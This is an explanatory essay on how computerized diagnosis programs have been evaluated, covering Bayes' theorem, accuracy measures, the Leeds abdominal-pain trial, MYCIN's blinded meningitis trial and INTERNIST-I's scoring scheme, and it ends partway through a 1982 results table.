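# Lessons from decades of evaluating computerized diagnosis for trusting AI reasoning

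## What is computerized diagnosis, and how is it judged?

Computerized diagnosis is the use of software to work out which disease explains a patient's symptoms, signs and test results. Researchers have built such software since about 1960, at first for narrow problems such as acute abdominal pain and later for all of internal medicine. In the 2020s, doctors and patients also began asking general-purpose AI systems diagnostic questions.

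A diagnosis is a judgement about which disease a patient has. Doctors usually start with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings, and then look for evidence that distinguishes between them. For a young man with pain low on the right side of the abdomen, the list might include appendicitis, an obstructed bowel and a pain that will go away by itself. A surgeon may order blood tests, or wait a few hours and examine him again. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)*, therefore objects to treating diagnosis as a one-time matching of a disease name to a set of findings. The findings arrive over time, and sometimes a doctor learns the answer only by starting a treatment and watching the response. Yet many tests of computer programs start from a finished write-up of the case, which leaves out the work of deciding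 what to ask and measure.

### Ledley and Lusted's scheme

Ledley and Lusted started the field with *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959). They analysed a doctor's reasoning using symbolic logic, probability and value theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes differ in worth).

The first step uses logic to list the possible diseases. It combines general medical knowledge (which findings can occur with which diseases) with the facts about one patient, and rules out any disease that contradicts them. For example, a disease that always causes fever is ruled out if the patient has none. The second step uses probability to rank the remaining diseases. The third uses value theory to choose the action with the best expected result. That action may not be treatment for the most likely disease, because a less likely one may be far more dangerous to miss.

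*Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* (Fieschi and Gouvernet, 1999) picks out two points in Ledley and Lusted's scheme that matter for later work. First, Ledley and Lusted attributed most diagnostic errors to diseases the doctor had not considered, so they wanted the stored knowledge to be exhaustive. Second, they distinguished two kinds of probability. The chance that a patient with a given disease shows a given symptom is textbook knowledge, which they took to be much the same everywhere. The base rate, meaning how common the disease is among the patients being assessed, varies with the place, the season and the kind of patient who comes in, so each practice has to estimate its own and keep it up to date.

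Fieschi and Gouvernet also point out gaps in the scheme. It fitted patients with one illness better than patients with several, and it treated every symptom as either present or absent. It also took all the findings as given at once and did not account for how a doctor decides what to look for next.

### The main kinds of program

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his team at the University of Leeds built the probability step almost as Ledley and Lusted had described it. Their program stored how often each finding occurs in each of seven conditions that bring people to hospital with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor filled in a form in ordinary English, and the computer printed a probability for each condition.

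A group at Stanford University took a different approach in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised on serious bacterial infections and which antibiotics to give for them. It used IF-THEN rules, each with a number, called a certainty factor, for the strength of the inference. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) describes this pairing of rules with numbers as the key insight of the work. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that asking infectious-disease specialists to tell all they knew was useless, so the builders talked through difficult patients with them and pressed them to justify each question and decision until they had individual inferences they could use. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It found the rules that could establish the goal and asked the doctor for any missing facts those rules needed. Specialists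 could read a rule and object to it. The program could also display the rules behind a conclusion, which mattered to the builders because they had seen doctors reject machines that gave results without justification.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a University of Pittsburgh program that, unlike the two approaches above, was meant to cover medicine as a whole. Its knowledge base held profiles of more than 500 diseases, built from some 3,550 possible findings, and the program ranked diseases by a points score. Each finding in a profile had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. The two numbers could differ widely. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, roughly half of patients have jaundice, but the disease is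 listed as a rare or unusual cause of jaundice. Miller and his colleagues acknowledged that these numbers were judgements made after reading the literature, because in most cases the literature contained no true measurements. Quick Medical Reference (QMR) later brought the same knowledge base to microcomputers. DXplain, which a team at Massachusetts General Hospital began in the mid-1980s, works similarly and covered 2,690 diseases by 2025.

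A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language, and nobody writes its disease profiles or rules. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Google's AMIE, with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE runs on a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no additional medical training. It chats with the patient by text and generates each question from a running list of possible diagnoses and the remaining gaps in the history. It then summarizes the history for the patient to correct and presents diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Anyone could look up the entry in the Leeds tables or a Pittsburgh disease profile that had caused an error, but a language model has no such entries. It instead provides prose, often a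 reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text the model writes before or with its answer.

### Bayes' theorem

Doctors judge a suspected disease by weighing how common it is and how well the findings support it. In *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, Hall and Round (1990) warn that people often weigh these with serious bias. They recommend Bayes' theorem because it makes every assumption explicit.

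The theorem is easiest to use with odds. If one patient in ten has a disease, the odds are 1 to 9. Write D for the disease and F for a finding. The theorem gives the probability of the disease once the finding is known:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) ÷ P(F)

The same formula holds for the absence of the disease, with "not D" in place of D. Divide the first equation by the second and P(F) cancels, which leaves:

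odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, P(F | D) ÷ P(F | not D), is how many times as often the finding F occurs in patients with the disease D as in those without it.

*Probability, clinical decision making and hypothesis testing* describes a doctor who suspects a rare disease and orders a test. The test is positive in 70% of patients who have the disease and in 2% of those who do not, so a positive result is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 2, or 35. The probability that the patient has the disease also depends on how common it is among such patients. If one in 1,000 has it, a positive result raises the odds from 1:999 to 35:999, a probability of about 3.4%. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has it, the same result raises the odds from 1:9 to 35:9, a probability of about 80%.

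A negative result works the same way. It occurs in 30% of patients with the disease and 98% of those without, a ratio of about 0.31, so it cuts the odds of disease to less than a third of their previous value. With several findings, one can multiply the odds by each ratio in turn, provided the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. If two findings tend to occur together whether or not the patient has the disease, multiplying by both ratios counts much of the same evidence twice.

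### Measures of accuracy

The same example in whole people, for 100,000 patients of whom one in 1,000 has the disease, looks like this:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 70 | 1,998 | 2,068 |
| Test negative | 30 | 97,902 | 97,932 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test or program identifies, here 70 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it wrongly labels as having it, here 1,998 of 99,900, or 2%. Each figure uses only one column of the table, so neither depends on how many patients are in the other column. Predictive value is the share of positive calls that are right, here 70 of 2,068, or the 3.4% given earlier. It uses a row, which includes patients from both columns, so it changes with the base rate.

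Overall accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is the figure people quote most readily, but it can be very misleading. The test in the table classifies 98% of patients correctly. A rule that declared everyone healthy would classify 99.9% correctly and never find a case.

Many programs give probabilities instead of a yes or no, and these need a separate check for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Among patients given a 70% chance of appendicitis, for example, about 70% should turn out to have it. A program can rank diseases perfectly and still be badly calibrated if it always lists the right disease first but gives it a probability of only 55%. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a program that gives every patient the base rate is well calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another.

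### What counts as the true diagnosis

All of these measures require a reference standard, the evidence treated as the true diagnosis, such as surgery, biopsy, autopsy or expert agreement. For the Leeds program, it was mostly what surgeons found when they operated.

*The Problem of Evaluation*, by MYCIN's builders, describes a harder case, in which MYCIN recommends treatment against four likely bacteria and the laboratory later grows a fifth, a rare one that no expert had expected. The program could be judged against what eventually turned out to be true, or against what an expert would conclude from the same information. The builders chose the second standard and counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both later proved mistaken. This is a fair test of whether a program reasons as well as a specialist on the facts available, but it cannot reveal an error that the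 specialists share.

A reference standard can also depend on the system it is used to test. Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, which allowed time for the illness to become clearer. But the treating doctors had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before they saw the patient, and the list may have influenced what they wrote in the chart.

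### Four questions a test can ask

*The Problem of Evaluation* separates four questions about a program: how good its advice is, whether its reasoning is correct, whether users accept it, and what effect it has once in wide use. Each question needs a different kind of study, and much confusion about diagnostic programs comes from treating them as one.

To test whether a program's answers are right, researchers run it on cases with a known diagnosis and count how many it gets right. Most of the work is in details such as who chose the cases and whether the judges knew which answers came from a machine. Some of MYCIN's early judges, who did know, objected to a computer assessing a sick patient at all, so the team later mixed the program's advice with recommendations from people without labeling it.

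*Are the reasons right?* Some builders did not think a program's reasons mattered as long as its advice was good, and MYCIN was never intended as a model of how doctors think. The stated reasons may be medically wrong, or they may be medically sound but have played no part in producing the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, even if that reasoning is medically wrong.

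*Does a doctor do better with the program?* Answering this requires comparing doctors with and without it, since a correct suggestion has no effect if the doctor ignores it or never asks for it. Fieschi and Gouvernet note that doctors' acceptance of a program does not depend on its expertise alone. MYCIN's builders concluded that they should first establish that the advice is good, so that if doctors still reject the program, the reason must be something else, perhaps its wording or the time it takes.

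The most important question is whether patients do better when the program is used, and it is also the hardest to answer from individual cases. Some patients with overwhelming infections die despite the best available treatment, and others recover on the wrong antibiotic. Separating the program's effect from luck requires comparing outcomes across many patients.

### Grounded and plausible answers

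A grounded answer depends on the relevant evidence and changes as it should when that evidence changes. A plausible answer is one a knowledgeable reader would believe, because the disease fits the case and the argument for it sounds like good medicine. Good answers are usually both grounded and plausible.

How plausible a diagnosis seems depends heavily on how well the patient matches the typical picture of the disease. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* distinguishes this match from how likely such a patient is to have the disease, and warns that even a perfect match does not guarantee the diagnosis. A write-up that matches every symptom to a rare disease may read well and still neglect the base rate, which is part of the relevant evidence.

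Being grounded is also different from being right. MYCIN's advice in the case of the fifth bacterium rested properly on everything known at the time, but it missed the organism. A program can also be right without grounding its answer in the patient's findings. About half of the patients in the Leeds team's 1971 trial had what the surgeons labelled non-specific abdominal pain, with no cause found or none that needed an operation. A program that printed "non-specific abdominal pain" for every patient would have been right about half the time without using any findings.

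Changing the details of a case can show whether an answer is grounded or only plausible. Suppose a program diagnoses appendicitis in a woman with fever and pain low on the right side of her abdomen. If her history also said that a surgeon removed her appendix ten years ago, appendicitis should fall to the bottom of the program's list of diagnoses. Changing her name, or the order in which the notes mention her symptoms, should leave the list as it was. If appendicitis stays at the top in every version, each time with a fluent paragraph about fever and tenderness, the paragraph is plausible but the answer is not grounded. Someone who read only the original version could not have known this.

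## How did programs for a single problem compare with specialists?

In the 1970s, two programs equalled or outscored specialists in careful trials, each on one narrow problem. The Leeds program diagnosed sudden abdominal pain, and surgeons often learned the true cause soon afterwards by operating. MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and researchers tested it mainly by asking other specialists whether they approved of its choices.

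### The Leeds trial

De Dombal's team ran its trial at the General Infirmary in Leeds from January to the start of December 1971 and published the results in 1972. The team tried to include every emergency patient at one surgical unit whose abdominal pain had begun within the past week. It excluded a baby and an unconscious patient, who could not give a history, and a third patient whose appendicitis remained in doubt even after an operation, which left 304 patients.

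Abdominal pain suited such an experiment because it was common enough to supply hundreds of cases in a year, and seven diagnoses covered more than 95% of them. Doctors usually made a diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and a physical examination, without waiting for slow laboratory tests, so a form could hold most of the evidence they used. Hasman adds in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999) that the choice of problem gave the team a reference standard, which made the program easier to evaluate.

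For each patient, the team entered into the computer the findings that the registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) had recorded on first seeing the case. The program's diagnosis was whichever of the seven conditions it rated most probable. The team kept this output from the surgeons because it might have changed how they handled the patient. The team also noted the diagnosis made by each doctor who saw the patient, from the house surgeon (the most junior) upwards, and compared all these diagnoses with the final one.

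| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program right | Most senior doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 149 | 136 | 117 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Perforated ulcer | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Other conditions | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 304 | 279 (91.8%) | 242 (79.6%) |

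Registrars were right 77.0% of the time and house surgeons 72.2%. These were reasonable results for the period, since the surgeon who wrote the standard textbook on the subject put his own accuracy at around 70%.

The program correctly diagnosed 37 more patients than the most senior doctor did, and 28 of those had either appendicitis or non-specific pain. Most of the difference was therefore in deciding whether a patient with a sore abdomen needed an appendix operation. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have non-specific pain, while the program did so in six. The senior doctors also missed more cases of appendicitis. They labelled six patients with appendicitis as having non-specific pain, and all six waited more than eight hours before surgery. Because the doctors made more errors of both kinds, the program's advantage can't be explained by a difference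 in readiness to diagnose appendicitis, such as surgeons accepting some needless operations in order to miss fewer cases.

De Dombal's team calculated that if the surgeons had followed the computer's advice, they would have performed six unnecessary abdominal operations and delayed no appendix operations. They actually performed more than twenty unnecessary operations. The comparison is a projection, since nobody acted on that advice, and a surgeon who had seen the printout might have overruled it when it was right.

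The team could have reported an accuracy of 94.9% (279 out of 294) instead of 91.8% by leaving out ten patients. Eight had urgent conditions outside the seven categories, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured bowel cancer, so the program could not name those conditions. In the other two cases, the doctors could not agree on what findings to enter, and the program gave no diagnosis. The team called the higher figure unrealistic because a doctor cannot know beforehand that a new patient has one of the seven conditions.

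### How far the Leeds result can be trusted

The trial put the program at a disadvantage against the senior doctors, who often arrived hours after the registrar, when changes in the patient's signs had made the diagnosis clearer. The program had only the first findings. The fairest comparison is with the registrars, who had the same information at the same time, and the program's lead over them was wider, at about 15 percentage points. Even its smaller lead over the senior doctors is unlikely to be luck. The team calculated that a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 trials if the two were equally accurate.

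Because the surgeons never saw the output, it could not influence the final diagnosis either. Brodeur and colleagues could not rule out that influence in their AMIE study. The reference standard was still weaker for non-specific pain than for other diagnoses. Some of those patients had an operation that found nothing, but others got better and went home. If a mild appendicitis had cleared up by itself, the team could not have known, and would have counted a correct diagnosis of appendicitis as a mistake.

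A larger reservation concerns the quality of the data. Hasman reports that at first a research assistant, not the treating doctor, typed the findings into the system. The findings were also cleaner than those in ordinary hospital notes. The team had checked how consistently doctors recorded each item, dropped those that doctors interpreted too differently, and defined the rest precisely. *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study by the Leeds team from the early 1970s, explains why this was necessary. When team members first interviewed and examined patients with abdominal pain, they disagreed about the findings as much as earlier, gloomy reports had predicted. After they agreed on common definitions, the disagreement fell quickly and considerably. In a series of 552 patients, faulty data could then account for diagnostic errors in at most 4.7% of cases.

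This work was a real achievement, but it means the program's 91.8% reflects both the software and a disciplined way of collecting evidence. Hasman thinks the structured form also improved the doctors' own diagnoses, probably because it led them to record more of the relevant facts. The trial did not separate the benefit of asking better questions from the benefit of calculating with the answers.

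The Leeds program's calculation used frequencies that the team had counted in real patients. Other researchers hoped to avoid such large surveys by asking experienced doctors to estimate the frequencies. When the Leeds team tried this, the program's performance fell significantly, according to Hasman. Both versions used Bayes' theorem, so the fall came from the estimates. Hasman also notes that the choice among the mathematical methods then in use affected performance less than the relevance of the data did.

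Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) finds poor design, bias, selective reporting and naive statistics in studies of computer diagnosis for the acute abdomen. Some of these criticisms apply less to the 1971 trial, which took patients as they arrived, fixed the time at which the data counted, and scored the cases the program could not handle as failures. But the people who built the program also designed the trial, and all the patients came from one surgical unit. Sutton later tested the program in three Scottish hospitals and reported in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) that it was right in 48% to 59% of cases, compared with 65% for the doctors.

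The Leeds trial showed that doctors could have most of the evidence they needed for a diagnosis and still combine it less well than a simple formula did. It covered only one unit and one set of carefully defined findings. Because the surgeons worked without the printout, the trial could not show whether using it would have improved their decisions.

### MYCIN's unblinded evaluations

MYCIN's builders had chosen agreement with experts as their standard, so they asked specialists to judge the program's advice. A doctor treating a serious infection often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism, and several choices may be defensible.

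*The Problem of Evaluation* describes two early studies of MYCIN's advice on bacterial infections of the blood. In the first, five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford, where the team had built the program, reviewed its advice on 15 cases and approved of just under 75% of it. They complained that they could not get a feel for the patients from a transcript of the program's questions, and wondered how the program could. For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited five reviewers from Stanford and five from other centres, and gave them copies of the patients' charts. Some took more than a year to return the forms, even though the team paid them a small fee. The team had improved MYCIN's knowledge considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%.

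This was discouraging, because the builders had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before letting doctors use it on patients. But they could not tell why the advice in the other quarter of cases had not been approved. MYCIN might have been giving bad advice. The reviewers, who knew they were assessing a computer, might have held it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. Or specialists might differ so much about treatment that even an excellent doctor would have scored no higher than 75%. To find out, the team needed reviewers who did not know which advice was MYCIN's and who also rated human doctors' advice on the same cases.

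### The blinded meningitis trial

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) ran such a test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, after the program's builders had extended it to meningitis. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its knowledge of meningitis chose ten difficult cases from past patients at a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. They included at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. The researchers summarized each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital stay up to the point of treatment.

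MYCIN and eight human prescribers received only the information in these summaries. The eight were five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a fellow (a doctor in advanced training in the field), a resident (a doctor at an earlier stage of training) and a medical student. They could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received were a tenth set of prescriptions.

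Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case they received the summary and the ten prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. The researchers asked them to write down their own choice of treatment first. The specialists then marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription or that one prescriber was a computer program.

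For each prescriber, the table shows the share of the 80 ratings that were favourable, the number of cases in which at least five of the eight evaluators approved, and the number in which the treatment would have failed against a treatable organism that the laboratory later identified.

| Prescriber | Favourable ratings | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases with ineffective treatment (of 10) |
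|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, range | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% was lower than the 75% that had disappointed its builders, but it was the highest of the ten scores. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Scores also declined roughly with level of training, from the fellow to the resident to the student, which suggests that the ratings measured something about medical skill.

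MYCIN's prescription failed to get majority approval in three cases, and in all three it was penicillin alone. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, a bacterial form, four evaluators had chosen penicillin themselves. The other four rejected MYCIN's prescription because they wanted to add another drug until the laboratory identified the organism. In the other two cases, most evaluators preferred a combination of two drugs. Penicillin would have worked against the organism in all three patients. The disagreement was about how much protection to give against other organisms while the diagnosis remained uncertain.

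The doctors who had treated the patients dealt with that uncertainty differently. Their prescriptions also covered every treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs cause side effects and raise the risk of further infection. A score based only on whether the treatment worked would have missed this difference from MYCIN, so the trial also needed expert opinion.

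Seven of the 100 prescriptions would have failed against a treatable organism, and five of those were for a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to its thoroughness, since it checked for a rare disease in every case once that disease was in its knowledge base. In the tuberculosis case, one subtle clue was that the patient had had headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before coming to hospital. The program also did not depend on a single striking finding. Another patient, with meningococcal meningitis, had purpura, a purple rash that points strongly to the disease. According to Yu and colleagues, MYCIN would have prescribed treatment for it even if the doctor had overlooked the rash, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also supported the diagnosis.

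The trial does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It received 52 favourable ratings, and the best-rated faculty member received 50. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the low scores at the bottom of the table contributed to it. Their analysis also appears to have used 80 totals, one from each evaluator for each prescriber. This helps show whether another panel of experts would rank the prescribers similarly, but is much weaker evidence that the ranking would hold for other patients, because the trial included only ten. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that they could not ask busy specialists to study more cases. They add that the team had tested the program less formally on several hundred others.

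### Disagreement between the experts

Letsinger, a graduate student in the group that built the program, later used the 800 ratings to compare every pair of evaluators. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight evaluators gave the same verdict.

Even 59% overstates how much the experts shared a view. Across all ten prescribers, they approved 53.5% of prescriptions. Two people who approved that share at random, without reading the cases, would agree with each other about half the time:

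0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

The first term is the chance that both approve, and the second is the chance that both reject. The evaluators did only slightly better than this.

Such disagreement limits the score any prescriber can reach, because several experts may reject a prescription that exactly matches another expert's choice. It also narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad prescribers. In the extreme case, where experts agree no more often than they disagree, each prescription gets about four approvals out of eight. Every prescriber then scores near 40 out of 80, so the trial could hardly detect an excellent one.

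Letsinger looked for a simple cause that the analysis could correct for. The disagreement was not confined to a few odd cases or a few prescribers. Differences in the evaluators' strictness did not explain it, and there were only faint signs of rival schools of thought. Carelessness played a small part. In 37 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator rejected the same treatment he had chosen himself, or rated the same treatment differently when it came from different prescribers. Some of these may have been reactions to the dose, which the evaluators could see but had been told to ignore.

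Letsinger then estimated what a leading expert could score by treating the evaluators' own prescriptions as if they had been entered in the trial and scoring them with the other evaluators' ratings. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them scored above MYCIN. This comparison slightly favored the evaluators, because they could have read the ten prescriptions before writing their own and been reminded of an option they had missed. Still, it suggests that the highest realistic score was not far above MYCIN's 65%, and well below the 90% that the builders had originally wanted.

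Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, warns against what he calls the "superhuman human" fallacy, which here would mean demanding of a program what no real specialist achieves. The 90% target was an example. Reading MYCIN's score as a 35% error rate would also be a mistake, because many of the rejections came from experts who also rejected each other's choices. But the same disagreement weakens the case for the program, because a high approval rate is weak evidence that a treatment was right if one expert's approval doesn't reliably predict another's.

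Blinding stopped the evaluators from marking MYCIN down, or up, for being a computer, and the human prescriptions provided scores to compare with its own. Together they showed that, in the opinion of outside experts, MYCIN could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists when given a written summary of a hard case. Comparing its choices with the organisms that the laboratory later found supports this without relying on opinion, though only for ten patients. The trial did not test whether doctors would accept MYCIN's advice or whether patients would benefit. People had also gathered and summarized the facts beforehand, much as trained staff had done in Leeds.

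### Limits of a narrow problem

The Leeds program depended more on its exact numbers than MYCIN did. It performed worse with doctors' estimates than with counted frequencies. Clancey and Cooper, two of MYCIN's researchers, varied the certainty factors attached to its rules and found that its decisions in the meningitis cases barely changed. The team concluded that the content and structure of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers. The programs' tasks probably explain the difference. The Leeds program had to put one disease first, so a small shift in probability could change its answer, whereas MYCIN could choose drugs that covered several likely organisms without ranking them precisely.

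Both approaches benefited from a short list of possibilities. The Leeds team could count every important finding in every disease because there were only seven categories, and MYCIN's builders could write detailed rules because they kept to a few kinds of infection. Chandrasekaran argues that an evaluation should therefore look at a program's intermediate conclusions and the structure of its reasoning, as well as its final answers, to judge whether the approach would scale up to a larger field. Hasman reports that attempts to extend the Leeds program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed. In 1982, Miller and his colleagues cited both trials in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant* and observed that nobody had yet successfully adapted a program built for a limited field to more general use.

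## How well did programs for all of internal medicine do?

Diagnosing diseases across all of internal medicine is harder than what the Leeds program or MYCIN had to do. INTERNIST-I had to consider hundreds of diseases, and its patients often had two or three at once. In tests on difficult cases between 1982 and 2025, programs of this kind named the right disease, alone or in a list, in roughly five to seven cases out of ten. Most of the other diseases they listed were not worth considering.

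### How INTERNIST-I scored a disease

Jack Myers, a physician whom other doctors consulted on their most puzzling cases, started the project at Pittsburgh in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that Pople's first version reasoned from anatomy and how diseases disturb the body. It was very slow and often got caught in loops, so they replaced it with a simpler scheme that added up points.

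The points came from the disease profiles. According to Miller's history of the project, a contributor, often a senior medical student, spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 articles about one disease and listed the findings that at least two separate groups had reported. The average profile had 85 findings. Myers did not let the team adjust a profile just to improve the program's results on a test case. Such changes might have made the program good at old test cases without making it better at new ones. After a wrong diagnosis, the team looked for a gap in the profile and filled it only if the literature supported the change.

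Three ratings determined the points, including the two numbers that each finding has in a profile:

- *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is the number for how strongly a finding suggests the disease. A finding rated 0 is too common to point anywhere. One rated 5 is pathognomonic, which means that it practically proves the disease.
- *Frequency* runs from 1, for a finding that patients with the disease rarely have, to 5, for one that essentially all of them have.
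- *Import*, from 1 to 5, is how badly the finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. A massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1.

Miller compares evoking strength to predictive value and frequency to sensitivity. Miller and colleagues give the points for each rating:

| Rating | Patient has the finding and the disease explains it (evoking strength) | Disease should cause the finding but the patient lacks it (frequency) | Patient has the finding but the disease does not explain it (import) |
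|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Take a patient with a long history of alcoholism whose liver biopsy shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein in damaged liver cells. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, Mallory bodies have an evoking strength of 3 and chronic alcoholism a strength of 2, so the disease gets 20 points and 10 points. Fever has a frequency of 4 in the profile, but this patient has no fever, which costs 15 points. Suppose the patient also has a finding with an import of 3 that is not in the profile. That costs another 10:

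20 + 10 − 15 − 10 = 5

Findings that nobody had checked did not affect the score, but the program used them to choose its next questions.

The scheme had some predictable weaknesses. If the team had left a finding out of a disease's profile by mistake, the disease lost the points it should have gained and was also penalized for not explaining the finding. Diseases that affect many organs had an unfair advantage because their profiles were long, so the team split some of them up, creating separate profiles for lupus of the kidney and lupus of the brain, for example. The program also counted evidence twice when findings usually occur together, such as a high level of one form of bilirubin (a yellow bile pigment) in the blood and bilirubin in the urine. Miller and colleagues found that this gave too much weight to the most common explanation for a group of findings.

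### How it chose between diseases

Ranking diagnoses by score is not enough when a patient has several diseases. If someone has both hepatitis and gout, the two diagnoses should not compete. INTERNIST-I therefore had to identify which diseases were rival explanations of the same findings. Its builders first tried a fixed classification, but many diseases belong in more than one category. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, affects both the liver and the lymph nodes. The builders replaced the classification with a rule that compares the findings each disease leaves unexplained.

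Write U(A) for the set of the patient's findings that disease A does not explain. Diseases A and B are competitors if

U(A) ⊆ U(B) or U(B) ⊆ U(A)

that is, if everything that one of them leaves unexplained is also unexplained by the other. Suppose a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver and a swollen joint. Disease A explains the jaundice and the liver, and disease B explains only the jaundice. A leaves the joint unexplained, while B leaves the joint and the liver, so they compete. Adding B to A would explain nothing more. Disease C explains only the joint. A and C each account for something that the other does not, so the patient may have both.

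The program took the disease with the highest score and grouped it with its competitors. If it had no competitors, the program concluded that the patient had the disease. Otherwise, the program reached that conclusion only if the disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points for a pathognomonic finding. Because only the lead mattered, the disease in the example above, with its 5 points, would have qualified if its nearest competitor had scored −85 or lower.

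When the lead was too small, the program asked questions. If the leading disease was 46 to 89 points ahead, the program asked about findings that would strongly confirm it. If two to four diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked whatever would best separate their scores. If five or more were that close, it asked about findings that these diseases usually cause, so that a few negative answers would eliminate some of them. It asked the useful questions about the patient's history and physical examination before requesting laboratory results.

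After reaching a conclusion, the program set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again with the rest. It gave diseases linked to the concluded one a bonus of 20 points times the frequency rating of the link. For instance, alcoholic hepatitis has a link rated 2 to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, so concluding alcoholic hepatitis added 40 points to hepatic encephalopathy. The program stopped when every remaining finding had an import of 1 or 2. If it ran out of useful questions before any disease had a sufficient lead, it usually displayed the competing diseases in order without choosing one. It could not withdraw a conclusion, even if later answers contradicted it.

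Miller and colleagues printed a consultation about a woman over 55 from a case published in 1969. The user entered 50 findings she had and 15 she did not. INTERNIST-I narrowed the first problem to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It then asked about findings such as fatty deposits in the skin and abnormal red blood cells. The negative answers favored hepatitis, and the program concluded that diagnosis. The links then added points for two consequences of liver disease, fluid in the abdomen and hepatic encephalopathy, and it concluded both. For encephalopathy it relaxed the usual threshold, because the lead was already nearly large enough and no helpful test remained. The team ended the run there, but the program would otherwise have looked for a cause of her arthritis and pleurisy.

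### The 1982 trial

Miller and colleagues tested the program on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), published teaching cases in which a doctor reasons towards a diagnosis that pathology then reveals. Miller (2002) later cited these cases as an example of a reliable, objective reference standard, because a laboratory test, biopsy or autopsy settles each diagnosis.

The team had run hundreds of cases through INTERNIST-I while building it, including many clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For the trial they chose 1969, a year whose CPCs they had not used, and took the 19 cases whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. They entered only the findings that the journal printed before the pathologist's report, and they did not change the knowledge base during the trial.

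The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses. The team compared the program with the Massachusetts General Hospital clinicians who had treated the patients, and with the case discussants, the experts who had reasoned through the cases at the conferences. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the program or doctor stated it definitely or ranked it first on a list of unresolved possibilities.

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
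|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong and definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong and tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

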